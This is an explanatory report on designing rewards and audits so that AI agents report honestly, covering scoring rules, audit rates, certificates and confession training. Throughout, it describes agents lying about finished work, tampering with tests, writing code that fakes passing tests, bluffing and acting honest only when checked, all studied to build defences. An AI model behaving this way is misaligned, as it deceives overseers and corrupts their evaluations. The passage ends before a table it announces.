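*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to follow whatever threshold the user states. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, the model had behaved the same at every threshold. The 2026 paper attributes this to a common training procedure that makes several attempts at each question, subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the spread of the rewards. If half the attempts are right and half are wrong, the right ones come out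 at +1 and the wrong ones at −1, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9. The procedure therefore removed the larger penalty for mistakes at high thresholds.

He and colleagues removed the division and kept the largest penalties from dominating training. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which their four-billion-parameter model abstained rose from 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. The model always met the threshold on school mathematics, but missed it by 38 points on average on a set of obscure factual questions. A reward can make abstaining optimal when the model's chance of being correct is below the threshold, but the model still has to recognise when that is the case.

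### What a proper score requires

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for a score-maximising agent if four conditions hold:

- Someone observes the outcome and records it correctly.
- The agent has no other stake in what it reports.
- The report does not influence the outcome.
- The agent cannot tamper with the outcome or the score.

If the recorded outcome is wrong, the rule still rewards the agent for honestly forecasting what will be recorded. If the developer applies the quadratic rule to their own verdict, the earlier agent, which was 95% sure of a bug but 90% sure that the developer would find nothing, expects the best score from reporting a 10% chance of a bug. Scoring the forecast against what customers later experience would bring the report closer to the agent's belief about the program. Some claims, such as that a program has no security flaws, may never be settled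 unless someone pays for a check.

An agent can make a false forecast come true by tampering with the outcome. If it is 70% sure its program works, it expects to lose 0.21 by saying so. If it forecasts failure with certainty and then breaks the program, it loses nothing. It could also forecast success with certainty and rewrite the test that decides the outcome. A different scoring formula would not solve this, because under any proper rule the best expected score comes from correctly forecasting success with certainty, correctly forecasting failure with certainty, or either one. The developer must remove the agent's access to the program and the test before asking for the forecast.

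### When the agent gains from a higher forecast

Suppose the developer gives more computing time to projects with better prospects, and this is worth k times the reported probability to the agent. The agent then maximises

kr − (r − p)² − p(1 − p)

The extra gain from raising r slightly is k, and the extra cost is 2(r − p). These are equal at

r = p + k/2

If k is 0.2, an agent with a belief of 0.7 reports 0.8. The exaggeration lowers its score by 0.01 but gains it 0.02 in computing time. The agent reports 1 whenever its belief is 0.9 or higher.

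A modest stake has a visible effect because the quadratic rule's penalty for small lies is very small. Multiplying the score by ten reduces the exaggeration from 10 percentage points to 1. A developer who knows k can also subtract k/2 from the report. With cheap talk, each such correction gave the agent a reason to exaggerate further. Here the score still applies to the figure the agent reports, so the agent would lose more in score than it gained by exaggerating further. The correction cannot separate beliefs between 0.9 and 1, which all produce the same report, and it fails if the developer has the wrong k.

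A bonus that the agent receives if the program works has no such effect, as long as the agent's report does not change the chance of success. The agent then expects the same bonus whatever it reports.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast that a bank will collapse can cause the collapse by leading customers to withdraw their money. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts have no such influence.

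Let f(r) be the probability of the event once the agent has reported r. Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if f(r) = r, so that the agent still believes it after making it. The expected quadratic loss is now

(r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r))

The agent can reduce the second term by making the outcome more certain. A very small exaggeration of an honest forecast barely raises the first term. Unless the honest forecast is 50%, the second term falls by more than the first rises.

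Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening if the agent forecasts 70%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the real probability by 0.4 points. An honest forecast of 70% gives the agent an expected loss of 0.21. Forecasting 100% raises the real probability to 82% and lowers the expected loss to 0.18. The agent's best report is therefore 100%, which overstates the real probability by 18 points.

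Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a formula for such cases. If p is the honest forecast and each point of exaggeration moves the real probability by α points, with α below 1/2, the best report is

r = p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α)

or the nearest possible probability if this lies outside the range from 0 to 1. Even when α is only 0.2, an agent whose honest forecast is 70% reports about 77%, and the real probability becomes about 71%.

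Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, so the probability of a run is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

There are three honest forecasts, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table compares them with a forecast of certainty.

| Forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected quadratic loss |
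|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% (honest) | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The system scores best by forecasting 100%, which makes a run almost certain. An honest forecast of 10% would probably have left the bank safe. Requiring honesty would not fully protect the bank, because honest forecasts of 10% and 90% receive the same score.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring report is almost never honest unless it is a forecast of 0 or 1. The error is limited if the forecast has little influence. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic rule, if a one-point change in the forecast moves the real probability by at most α points, the best-scoring report is off by at most α/2. A forecast that few people read is therefore fairly safe to score in the ordinary way.

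Choosing another proper rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the best report as close to honest as desired. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, like paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

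They also consider training methods that hold the outcome's probability fixed while adjusting the forecast, then update the probability and repeat. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 60% moves towards 10%, and one that starts above 60% moves towards 90%. Both end points are honest, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive. The method also requires training to produce a forecaster that ignores its own influence on the outcome. An agent that maximises its actual score would still forecast 100%.

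Chan proposes paying the agent a fixed fee and auditing its forecast, with an expected penalty that grows as the forecast moves away from the true probability. Since the forecast doesn't affect the fee, the agent does best by reporting honestly to avoid the penalty. Adding the same audit to an ordinary proper score reduces manipulation but does not eliminate it, because the agent can still raise its score by making the event more predictable. Chan doubts that the method will transfer easily to algorithms. Developers can subtract a penalty from a model's training reward, but the auditor also needs some independent idea of the true probability, and a false forecast may look as plausible as an honest one.

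### Ask for a forecast for each action

A forecast often influences the outcome only through what people decide to do about it. Suppose health authorities will impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a surge in Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and that a surge is certain without distancing but impossible with it. No single forecast can then be right. Boeken and colleagues suggest asking for a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each action. Here it would put the chance of a surge at 100% without distancing and 0% with it, which is correct whatever the authorities do.

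A correct forecast now exists, but an ordinary proper score may still not reward it. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent how likely each of two repairs is to work and applies the more promising one. The agent believes that repair A has a 50% chance and repair B a 25% chance. If it says so, the developer applies A, and the agent's expected loss on that forecast is 0.25. If it says 20% for A and 25% for B, the developer applies B, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. The lie halves the developer's chance of success, and nobody discovers it because nobody tries repair A. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores in general fail to reward truthful forecasts when the forecasts can influence which action is chosen.

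One solution is to reward the agent when the chosen repair works. If the reward is 1 point, steering the developer to B reduces the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.25. This reward alone gives the agent no reason to state exact probabilities, since it could say 90% and 10% and get the same result. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a proper score for the chosen repair, small enough that it can never outweigh the difference in expected reward between the repairs. Here a score between 0 and 0.2 would work. The developer has to know roughly how large that difference is.

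The alternative is to stop rewarding predictability. The developer would like to charge the agent only for its error, (r − p)², but doesn't know p. If the developer can apply the chosen repair to n similar programs, with n at least 2, and a share s of them work, they can charge

(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

On average this equals the agent's squared error, so the agent gains nothing by steering the developer towards the more predictable repair. But it isn't penalised for lying about the repair that the developer doesn't choose. If the developer sometimes picks a repair at random, every forecast has a chance of being scored, and honesty about both repairs becomes strictly best. However, the developer will then sometimes apply the worse repair.

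## Pay for evidence and check a share of the reports

A proper scoring rule scores a report against the outcome, and finding out the outcome may take the developer some work. Testing a coding agent's program on realistic data, for example, might take a person several hours. The developer can avoid most of this work by testing only some of the programs, or by asking the agent for evidence that is quick to check.

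### How often to check

Take the coding agent that earns 10 for "done" and 2 for "failed". Suppose the developer now checks each "done" with probability q. If the check exposes a lie, the agent loses the 10 and pays a penalty L. When the program has failed, a false "done" is worth 10(1 − q) − qL on average, so telling the truth is optimal when

10(1 − q) − qL ≤ 2

which rearranges to q ≥ 8/(10 + L).

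| Penalty L for a lie | Lowest check rate q that makes truth optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 0.2 |

When the program works, "done" pays 10 whether or not anyone checks it, so the agent has no reason to falsely report a failure. The checks make the payment depend on whether the program works, which fixed payments for the two reports could not do.

The table assumes that the agent knows its program has failed. If the agent is unsure, the developer has to check more often. Suppose the penalty is 30, the check rate is 0.2, and the agent thinks its program has a 10% chance of working. It expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 from saying "done", which is more than the 2 it gets for saying "failed", so it says "done" even though it believes the program has probably failed. To make it say "failed" whenever it thinks failure is more likely than not, the developer has to double the check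 rate to 0.4. With no penalty, even checking every report is not enough, because the agent says "done" whenever it sees more than a 20% chance of success.

### Which reports to check

Economists have worked out how to use checks sparingly. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, describes a firm that owes money to an investor. Only the firm knows how much it earned, unless someone pays for an audit. If two unaudited reports required different payments, the firm would always give the one with the smaller payment, so every unaudited report must require the same payment. If audits cannot be random, the best contract therefore has the firm pay a fixed sum and triggers an audit only when the firm says it earned too little to pay. This contract resembles an ordinary loan in which bankruptcy serves as the audit.

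A developer should likewise check the reports a liar would want to give. The coding agent gains from a false "done" but not from a false "failed", so checking admissions of failure wastes effort unless admitting failure earns the agent a second rewarded attempt, which gives it a reason to report failure falsely.

Townsend also shows that random audits can be better than guaranteed ones. If an exposed liar loses everything, a guaranteed audit is more than enough to deter lying, and a somewhat lower probability of audit still deters it at less cost.

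In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) extend the theory to anyone who demands money from people whose wealth is hidden, such as a tax collector or a gang of bandits. In their efficient schemes, the audit probability falls as reported wealth rises, and the highest report is never worth auditing. People whom an audit finds truthful receive a rebate, which encourages honesty because liars cannot collect it. Honest people therefore prefer to be audited.

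The developer can use the same method without a penalty. Suppose an unchecked "done" earns 2.5 and a "done" that passes a check earns 40. With a check rate of 0.2, an agent with a working program averages 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 40 = 10. An agent that knows its program has failed averages 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 from lying, the same as it gets from admitting the failure. The bonus replaces a penalty of 30. It does not deter an unsure agent from saying "done", though, because the agent loses nothing on average if the program has failed and might earn the 40 if it works.

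Both schemes rely on the developer continuing to check. If a check costs the developer 1 and catching a false "done" saves 20, checking is worthwhile only when at least 5% of "done" reports are false. Once the agent has become honest, the developer therefore gains by no longer checking, and an agent that realises this gains by lying again. Pollrich (2017) adds in *Mediated audits* that outsiders find it very hard to tell whether someone is keeping a promise to audit at random. A developer can deal with both problems by having a program pick reports at random and check them automatically.

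### How large a penalty can be

By the formula, checking one report in a thousand would be enough if the penalty were 7,990. Townsend notes that if an agent's possible loss is unlimited, the audit rate can come arbitrarily close to zero. Border and Sobel exclude such schemes by assuming that nobody can pay more than they own, and point out that courts would stop a manager from torturing subordinates. They also limit rewards, because nobody would believe a promise to pay an arbitrarily large sum.

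A penalty in training can be set to any size, but the training method can limit its effect. GRPO, the common procedure mentioned earlier, compares a group of attempts at each task and often divides their scores by the spread of the group's scores. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attempt's adjusted score then has a lower limit, which is −3.75 in a group of 16. A penalty of a million therefore has little more effect than a penalty of a hundred.

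### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose a check misses a share m of false "done" reports and wrongly condemns a share e of true ones. The agent is honest about a failure if

q(1 − m)(10 + L) ≥ 8

and honest about a success if

qe(10 + L) ≤ 8

A checker that misses half of all lies therefore doubles the necessary check rate, from 0.2 to 0.4 when the penalty is 30. A penalty and check rate can make honesty strictly best in both cases only if the checker flags false reports more often than true ones (1 − m > e).

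The same boundary appears in training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. As long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, its errors mainly slow learning. If it accepts wrong answers more often, training makes the model worse. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial checker errors reproduced the boundary.

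These averages can hide clustered errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models using test suites that accepted some wrong programs, and found that training did not increase the share of such programs overall. But close to half of the reward that the tests wrongly gave went to programs with real bugs. These rewards were concentrated on tasks that one could identify in advance, so an agent that recognised those tasks could safely lie about them.

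A developer cannot find these errors from the checker's records alone. If a checker accepts two programs and one is wrong, the records look the same whichever one it is. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no method relying only on those records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers. Auditing some accepted answers with a more reliable method provides the missing information. Moya and colleagues used such audits to correct the training of a language model, which then made fewer accepted errors and gave more correct answers. Their proof requires the correction to outweigh the reward that the errors still earn.

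### When the agent can predict a check

The agent's incentive to report truthfully depends on the chance that the specific report will be checked, which may differ from the average. Suppose the penalty is 10, so a check rate of 40% is enough to deter lying. Half the jobs are long, and the developer checks 80% of short jobs and no long ones. The average rate is 40%, but the agent can safely lie about every long job that fails. The check rate has to be high enough for each kind of report the agent can distinguish.

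In Townsend's scheme for random audits, the draw happens after the report, so the agent cannot know whether it will be checked when it chooses what to say. A developer should also make sure that nothing the agent sees beforehand reveals which reports will be checked, such as extra logging on the jobs that someone will inspect. An agent that can tell training from ordinary use can similarly be honest in training, where checks are frequent, and lie afterwards.

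If the developer can guess which reports are likely to be false, checking those first raises the chance of catching a lie without requiring more checks.

### Audits during training

Li and colleagues tested this on a four-billion-parameter model that was learning to solve programming problems. Its programs had to pass a test, but the grader would also run a test function that the model had written itself. The model could therefore cheat by writing a function that approved anything. A pass earned 3.5, a program that ran but failed earned 0.5, and a cheat that an audit exposed earned −2.5. By the audit formula, honesty pays only if

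3.5(1 − q) − 2.5q ≤ 0.5

so the auditor has to check at least half of the cheats. At the start, about 24% of the model's attempts were cheats. The table shows how often it cheated in the last ten of 40 training steps.

| Audits | Reward for an exposed cheat | Share of attempts that cheated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | none exposed | 53% |
| A third of passes, chosen at random | −2.5 | 46–56% |
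| A third of passes, starting with the problems that had the fewest passes | −2.5 | close to 0 |
| All passes | 0.5 | 1–21% |
| All passes | −2.5 | 0 |

Random audits of a third of passes failed, as the formula predicts. Targeted audits with the same budget rule succeeded for two reasons. They found more cheats: 55–63% of early checks exposed one, compared with 44–46% when the researchers took the problems in random order. They also corrected the cheats that training would have reinforced most, because GRPO reinforces a pass more strongly when few other attempts at the same problem pass. The targeted audits needed about half as many checks in total, since there were fewer passes to check once the cheating stopped.

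The fourth row shows why an exposed lie should earn less than an honest failure. If both earn 0.5 and every pass is audited, a model neither gains nor loses by cheating, and some cheating remained.

A heavier penalty could not fully replace checks. With a penalty of −11.5, the formula requires a check rate of 20%. Li and colleagues tried this penalty with targeted audits of only 10% of passes. Cheating fell to 2%, then rose to 10% by the end of the run and to 45% when they continued training. They used two small models on two tasks, and their audits were reliable. They expect that an auditor with blind spots would push a model towards those blind spots.

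### Evidence the agent can withhold

If an agent can prove what happened, the developer may be able to learn the truth without auditing its reports or punishing lies. Suppose a coding agent's log shows that its program passed 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tests, with each result equally likely. The agent can show or withhold the log but cannot alter it. Its objective is to make the developer's estimate of the pass rate as high as possible.

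If the developer assumed 50% whenever the log was missing, an agent with 75% or 100% would show its log. The silent agents would then average 25%. A developer who realised this would assume 25%, so an agent with 50% would show its log too. The average among silent agents would fall to 12.5%, so an agent with 25% would also show its log. Only an agent with 0% would have nothing to gain from showing its log, so the developer could infer 0% from a missing log.

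Economists call this process unravelling. The best-known versions of the argument are in 1981 articles by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. An earlier version of Milgrom's article, *Good News and Bad News* (1979), describes a salesman whose customers assume that anything he doesn't tell them about a product is unfavourable.

The argument assumes that the evidence cannot be forged, that the agent loses nothing by showing it, that everyone knows the agent wants a high estimate, and that the developer draws the sceptical conclusion from silence. It also assumes that the developer knows the agent has evidence. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, some sellers know nothing about the quality of their goods, so sellers with bad goods can stay silent and pass for uninformed ones. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes a similar point about witnesses, since a listener may be unsure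 of both the facts and what the witness knows.

A small amount of such doubt is enough to protect an agent with a bad result. Suppose a technical fault leaves a fifth of jobs without a log, regardless of the program's quality. The developer's best estimate for a missing log is then about 27%, so agents with 0% or 25% withhold their logs and agents with 50% or more still show theirs.

In practice, voluntary disclosure is often incomplete. From 2011, restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, could choose whether to publish their hygiene grades. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of inspections led to a published grade. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones published less often than the weaker ones. The researchers think some good restaurants showed their confidence by not publishing. In their review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010),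 Dranove and Jin consider whether governments should make disclosure compulsory, since sellers often don't disclose voluntarily. A developer can make an agent's disclosure compulsory by having the testing software save every log automatically, so the agent can't choose what to show or use a missing log as an excuse.

### When the agent can prove only one answer

For some questions, only one answer can be proved. An input that makes a program fail proves it has a bug, but passing a set of tests doesn't prove it has none. An agent that says "correct" therefore has no proof to offer, and the lack of proof doesn't show whether its report is true.

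The failing input is an example of a certificate, which is evidence attached to a claim that a checker can confirm. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a reward that pays r for "buggy" with a certificate the checker accepts, and b for "correct", which nobody can check. "Buggy" with a failed certificate earns nothing. Suppose the checker accepts a share p of the agent's certificates. On a buggy program, the honest verdict is then worth pr on average, while calling the program correct is a bluff worth b for certain. Honesty pays better when

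pr/b > 1

If p is 0.735 and b is 0.5, r must exceed 0.5/0.735 = 0.68. If r is 0.6, the honest verdict would be worth only 0.44, so an optimiser would call the program correct even if it knew about the bug.

The agent's honesty now depends on its ability to find proof. If it can tell that a program is buggy but finds a failing input only 30% of the time, r must exceed 1.67. The developer can instead make bluffing less rewarding by auditing some "correct" verdicts with slower tests. If these tests expose a fifth of the bluffs, and each exposed bluff loses the agent 0.5, a bluff is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 on average. With p at 0.735, r then must exceed only 0.41.

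### Tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov trained small language models with GRPO, without dividing by the spread of the scores. They used three tasks:

- **Code review.** Half of the Python programs were correct, and the other half had one small change that introduced a bug. In one example, a function computed a term of a sequence with n − 2 in place of n − 1. Given the input (1, 5, 2), it returned 7 instead of 9, so that input was a valid certificate. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini.
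- **Logic.** A Qwen2.5-3B model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules, with proofs two or three levels deep. The reward paid 0.6 for an unproved claim that the conclusion followed. It paid r for "does not follow" with a complete list of everything that did follow.
- **School mathematics.** A Qwen2.5-1.5B model could answer a problem or say "I don't know". Here the bluff was to claim ignorance of a problem it could solve.

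In the logic task, either verdict can be proved with a certificate, so a developer would not need to reward unproved claims. Models rewarded only for valid certificates stayed 90–99.5% honest. The researchers deliberately rewarded unproved claims to imitate code review in a setting with an exact checker and an unlimited supply of problems.

They measured honesty as the share of relevant cases in which the model gave the honest verdict, such as calling a buggy program buggy. They counted a run as surviving if honesty ended at 60% or more and as collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. The table shows the nearest values of pr/b at which every run collapsed or survived, with p measured before this training. In two rows, the model had first gone through extra training that rewarded only valid certificates.

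| Task | Success rate p | Every run collapsed at pr/b of | Every run survived at pr/b of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two levels, extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three levels, extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code review, Qwen | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code review, Phi | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
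| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above a ratio of 1 ended in collapse. In the mathematics task, the collapse was severe when bluffing earned more reward. With a high penalty for wrong answers, the model said "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

The tasks are narrow and the models are small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Many of the table's entries, including all those for code, are each based on a single run. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing scores by their spread, as many developers do, would lower the threshold for the two-level logic model to about 0.77, but did not test this.

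### Why honesty can fall before it rises

The simple threshold considers only buggy programs. Training also includes correct ones, for which "correct" is the right answer. Learning to say "correct" about these programs makes the model more likely to say it about buggy ones too. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards the buggy programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. These programs matter most because a group of attempts that all give the same verdict cannot teach the model to prefer one verdict over the other. The term κ is the pull from correct programs:

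κ = s × (W_correct × c) / (W_buggy × b)

- W_correct and W_buggy measure how undecided the model is about each kind of program. If it calls a program buggy with probability h, that program adds h(1 − h) to the total.
- c is the amount the model loses by calling a correct program buggy. In the code task this equals b.
- s is how strongly an update from a correct program affects verdicts on buggy ones, compared with an update from another buggy program.

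The formula is an approximation for small training steps and uses an average value of s for all programs. Before training, the Qwen code model had s = 0.89 and W_correct/W_buggy = 1.04, which gives κ = 0.92. Its p̃ was 0.67, slightly below its plain success rate of 0.735. Honesty should therefore rise from the first step only if pr/b is above about 2.1.

But κ does not stay at 0.92, because W_correct shrinks as the model becomes certain about correct programs, which weakens the pull. A run with a ratio between 1 and 2.1 should therefore become less honest at first and then recover. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen model called buggy fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps, then rose to 39% by step 100. The corresponding figure for the two-level logic model fell only from 99% to 84–94% at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, then recovered to 94–98%. A developer who stopped the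 code run at step 40 would have wrongly concluded that the reward had failed.

Training without the correct programs removes the pull. In one such run, the Qwen model called 92% of buggy programs buggy after ten steps, but by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

### The race below the threshold

The success rate also changes during training, because the checker rewards only valid certificates and the model gets better at producing them. Below the threshold, bluffing earns more reward at first, so honest attempts become rarer and the model has fewer chances to improve. If its success rate rises enough before the attempts disappear, honesty recovers.

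To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery. The lottery gave a reward of r for an honest verdict with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not the certificate was valid. Both rewards had the same expected value at the start, but only the checker rewarded improvement.

In one comparison on two-level logic, b was 0.6 and r was 0.737. With an initial success rate of 0.77, an honest attempt was worth 0.57, slightly less than a bluff. In all four models trained with the checker, honesty fell sharply, to lows of between 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85% by step 160. By then their success rate had risen to about 0.87, so an honest attempt was worth 0.64. In all four models trained with the lottery, honesty fell to 1% or less.

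Across nine such pairs below the threshold, five of the models trained with the checker survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. All nine lottery models collapsed. The higher success rate was mostly real improvement. By the end of the four runs just described, it had risen by 12 percentage points, and only about 1 of those points came from the models attempting easier problems.

A run can survive only if the model starts close to the threshold. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs survived, and at 0.80 none did. Before the three runs on three-level logic at a ratio of 0.92 finished, the researchers recorded a prediction that each had a 4–13% chance of surviving. None survived, and they ended at 20–47% honesty, while the lottery models ended near zero.

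### Paying too much for proof

Raising r increases honesty about buggy programs, but it can also make a model call correct programs buggy. Updates from buggy programs then push the model towards "buggy" more strongly than correct programs pull it back. The ceiling follows from the same approximation as κ:

p̃r/b = 1 + (W_correct × c) / (s′ × W_buggy × b)

where s′ is the effect of updates from buggy programs on verdicts about correct ones, compared with updates from other correct programs. For both code models, this puts the ceiling at a pr/b of about 2.2. The table shows their verdicts after 100 steps, except that the Phi run at 1.25 lasted 200.

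| pr/b | Qwen: buggy programs called buggy | Qwen: correct programs called correct | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models look best to a developer who counts only the bugs they report, but they wrongly call about half of the correct programs buggy. These false reports get no reward, because no valid certificate exists for a correct program. The models make them because training has strengthened a general tendency to say "buggy".

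With b at 0.5 and p at 0.735, a ratio of 2.2 means r is about 1.5. A developer of such a model would therefore choose r between 0.68 and 1.5, with some margin at both ends, and test the model on correct programs as well as buggy ones. The logic models showed almost no such effect, partly because they were penalised more for a wrong verdict about a conclusion that did follow.

### Start generously, then cut the payment

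A developer may want to use a lower r than the initial threshold allows. The race suggests training with a high r first, so that the model improves, then lowering r once the model's new success rate p satisfies pr/b > 1 at the lower value.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained the two-level logic model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the payment r to the level that had originally given a ratio of 0.95. The model's success rate was now 0.87, so the actual ratio was 1.06. The model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps, whereas honesty fell sharply in models trained at the lower payment from the start.

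The gain was larger on three-level logic. Extra training that rewarded only valid certificates raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. The researchers then set r at 1.39 times b, which is below the original model's threshold but above the improved model's. In three runs, the improved model's honesty never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%. When the original model was trained with the same r, its honesty fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%.

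Waiting until pr/b exceeds 1 may be more cautious than necessary. The two-level model's success rate did not improve during the generous phase with the lottery, and its ratio was 0.93 when the lower payment began. Its honesty fell to 29% but recovered to 83%. The schedule has had few tests, since all of these runs started from one model for each version of the generous phase.

### Whether a bluffing model still represents the truth

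A model that stops giving the honest verdict might have lost the ability to recognise it. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Before training, they fitted the probe to detect whether a logic problem's conclusion followed from its premises. They then applied it unchanged to ten two-level models whose honesty had collapsed.

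Given one problem of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. The collapsed models therefore represented the difference, even though they almost always answered that the conclusion followed. This is evidence that they were bluffing rather than having simply become worse at logic, but a probe can find information that a model does not use when it answers.

The probe would have been less useful as a lie detector. Training had shifted its scores, so at the original cutoff it classified the conclusion as valid in 55–98% of the problems where the conclusion was invalid. A developer using that cutoff would have accepted most of the bluffs. To use the information that remained in the scores, the developer would have needed some problems with known answers to set a new cutoff after training.

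## Reward admissions separately from the work

A coding agent often knows things about its own conduct that an evaluator would need hours to discover. Suppose it cannot solve a task, so it writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The tests pass, although the program does nothing useful. The agent could admit this in one sentence and point to the lines that prove it. But developers usually score the work and the report together, so the agent loses the reward from the shortcut if it admits to taking it.

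### What an admission costs

Suppose an agent passes its tests by taking a shortcut that the grading program never finds by itself. The agent receives a reward of 10 if it says nothing about the shortcut and 2 if it admits to it.

The developer could add a bonus h for an accurate account of the agent's conduct, with a judge deciding which accounts are accurate. Let v be the probability that the judge accepts a true admission and f the probability that it accepts a false denial. Admitting the shortcut then pays better if

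2 + vh > 10 + fh

which rearranges to

h(v − f) > 8

If v is 0.9 and f is 0.5, the bonus has to exceed 20, twice the most the agent can earn for its work. The required bonus rises with the amount a shortcut earns.

Alternatively, the agent could keep the 10 whatever it admits. The 8 on the right then becomes 0, and any positive bonus makes admission the better choice as long as v is greater than f.

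### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method built on this separation. A confession is a second output in which a model reports on its own conduct, and training scores it only for honesty. The method has five steps:

1. The model answers a user's request in the ordinary way.
2. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer, asks the model for a report on that answer.
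3. The model lists every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, and says whether it followed each one. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model, the judge, scores the report on whether the list is complete, whether the analysis is accurate and whether the report covers the uncertainties.
5. Training applies this score only to the confession. Nothing in the confession can raise or lower the reward for the answer.

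ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that OpenAI trained confessions 25% of the time, on different examples from the ones it used to train answers.

The fifth step also addresses an incentive to misbehave and then confess. If the judge accepts true admissions more readily than true claims of good conduct, an agent that adds the rewards for its work and its confession gains by doing this. OpenAI applies the confession's score only to the confession, so training does not directly reinforce the misbehaviour. The separation is imperfect because the same parameters produce both outputs, and training on one can affect the other.

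The judge does not need to know beforehand whether the model misbehaved. (If developers knew that, they could penalise the misbehaviour directly.) Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up from OpenAI, that developers can therefore add confessions to all their ordinary training tasks, instead of only to special tests of honesty.

### Why honesty might be the easier option

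Barak and colleagues compare the confession to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in and keep the proceeds. They accept that a model might fool the confession judge just as it fools the grader of its work, but argue that lying to the judge is usually a harder way to get the reward than confessing honestly.

They give the example of a programming problem on which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick is the better choice when the model answers. Suppose a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its judge. An honest confession is still the better choice if the judge can verify it more than half the time. An honest confession has better odds than an honest attempt because the model only has to show how it cheated, not solve the problem.

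This is the condition that v must exceed f. It resembles the earlier threshold for certificates, where honesty about a bug benefited the agent only if it could prove the bug often enough. Barak and colleagues expect v to be high because a model that cheated deliberately already has the evidence, and because checking one specific accusation is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. They also expect more blatant misconduct to be easier to prove.

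The argument is weaker for misconduct that leaves little evidence. If a model chose a poor method because it expected the grader to prefer that method, the judge may be unable to confirm the motive, and v could fall below f. Like any other evaluator, a judge with predictable blind spots also rewards the confession it is inclined to believe.

### What the model confessed to

OpenAI used the method on a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model, then tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke it into cheating, scheming, inventing facts or breaking instructions. On average across these tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

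This percentage is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so it does not show how much misconduct the model concealed. If a model misbehaved in 10% of cases, a figure of 4.4% would mean it failed to confess to 44% of its misconduct.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news summary of the research, reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. The table shows the results for the five evaluations that tested for hallucination, which is when a model states invented facts.

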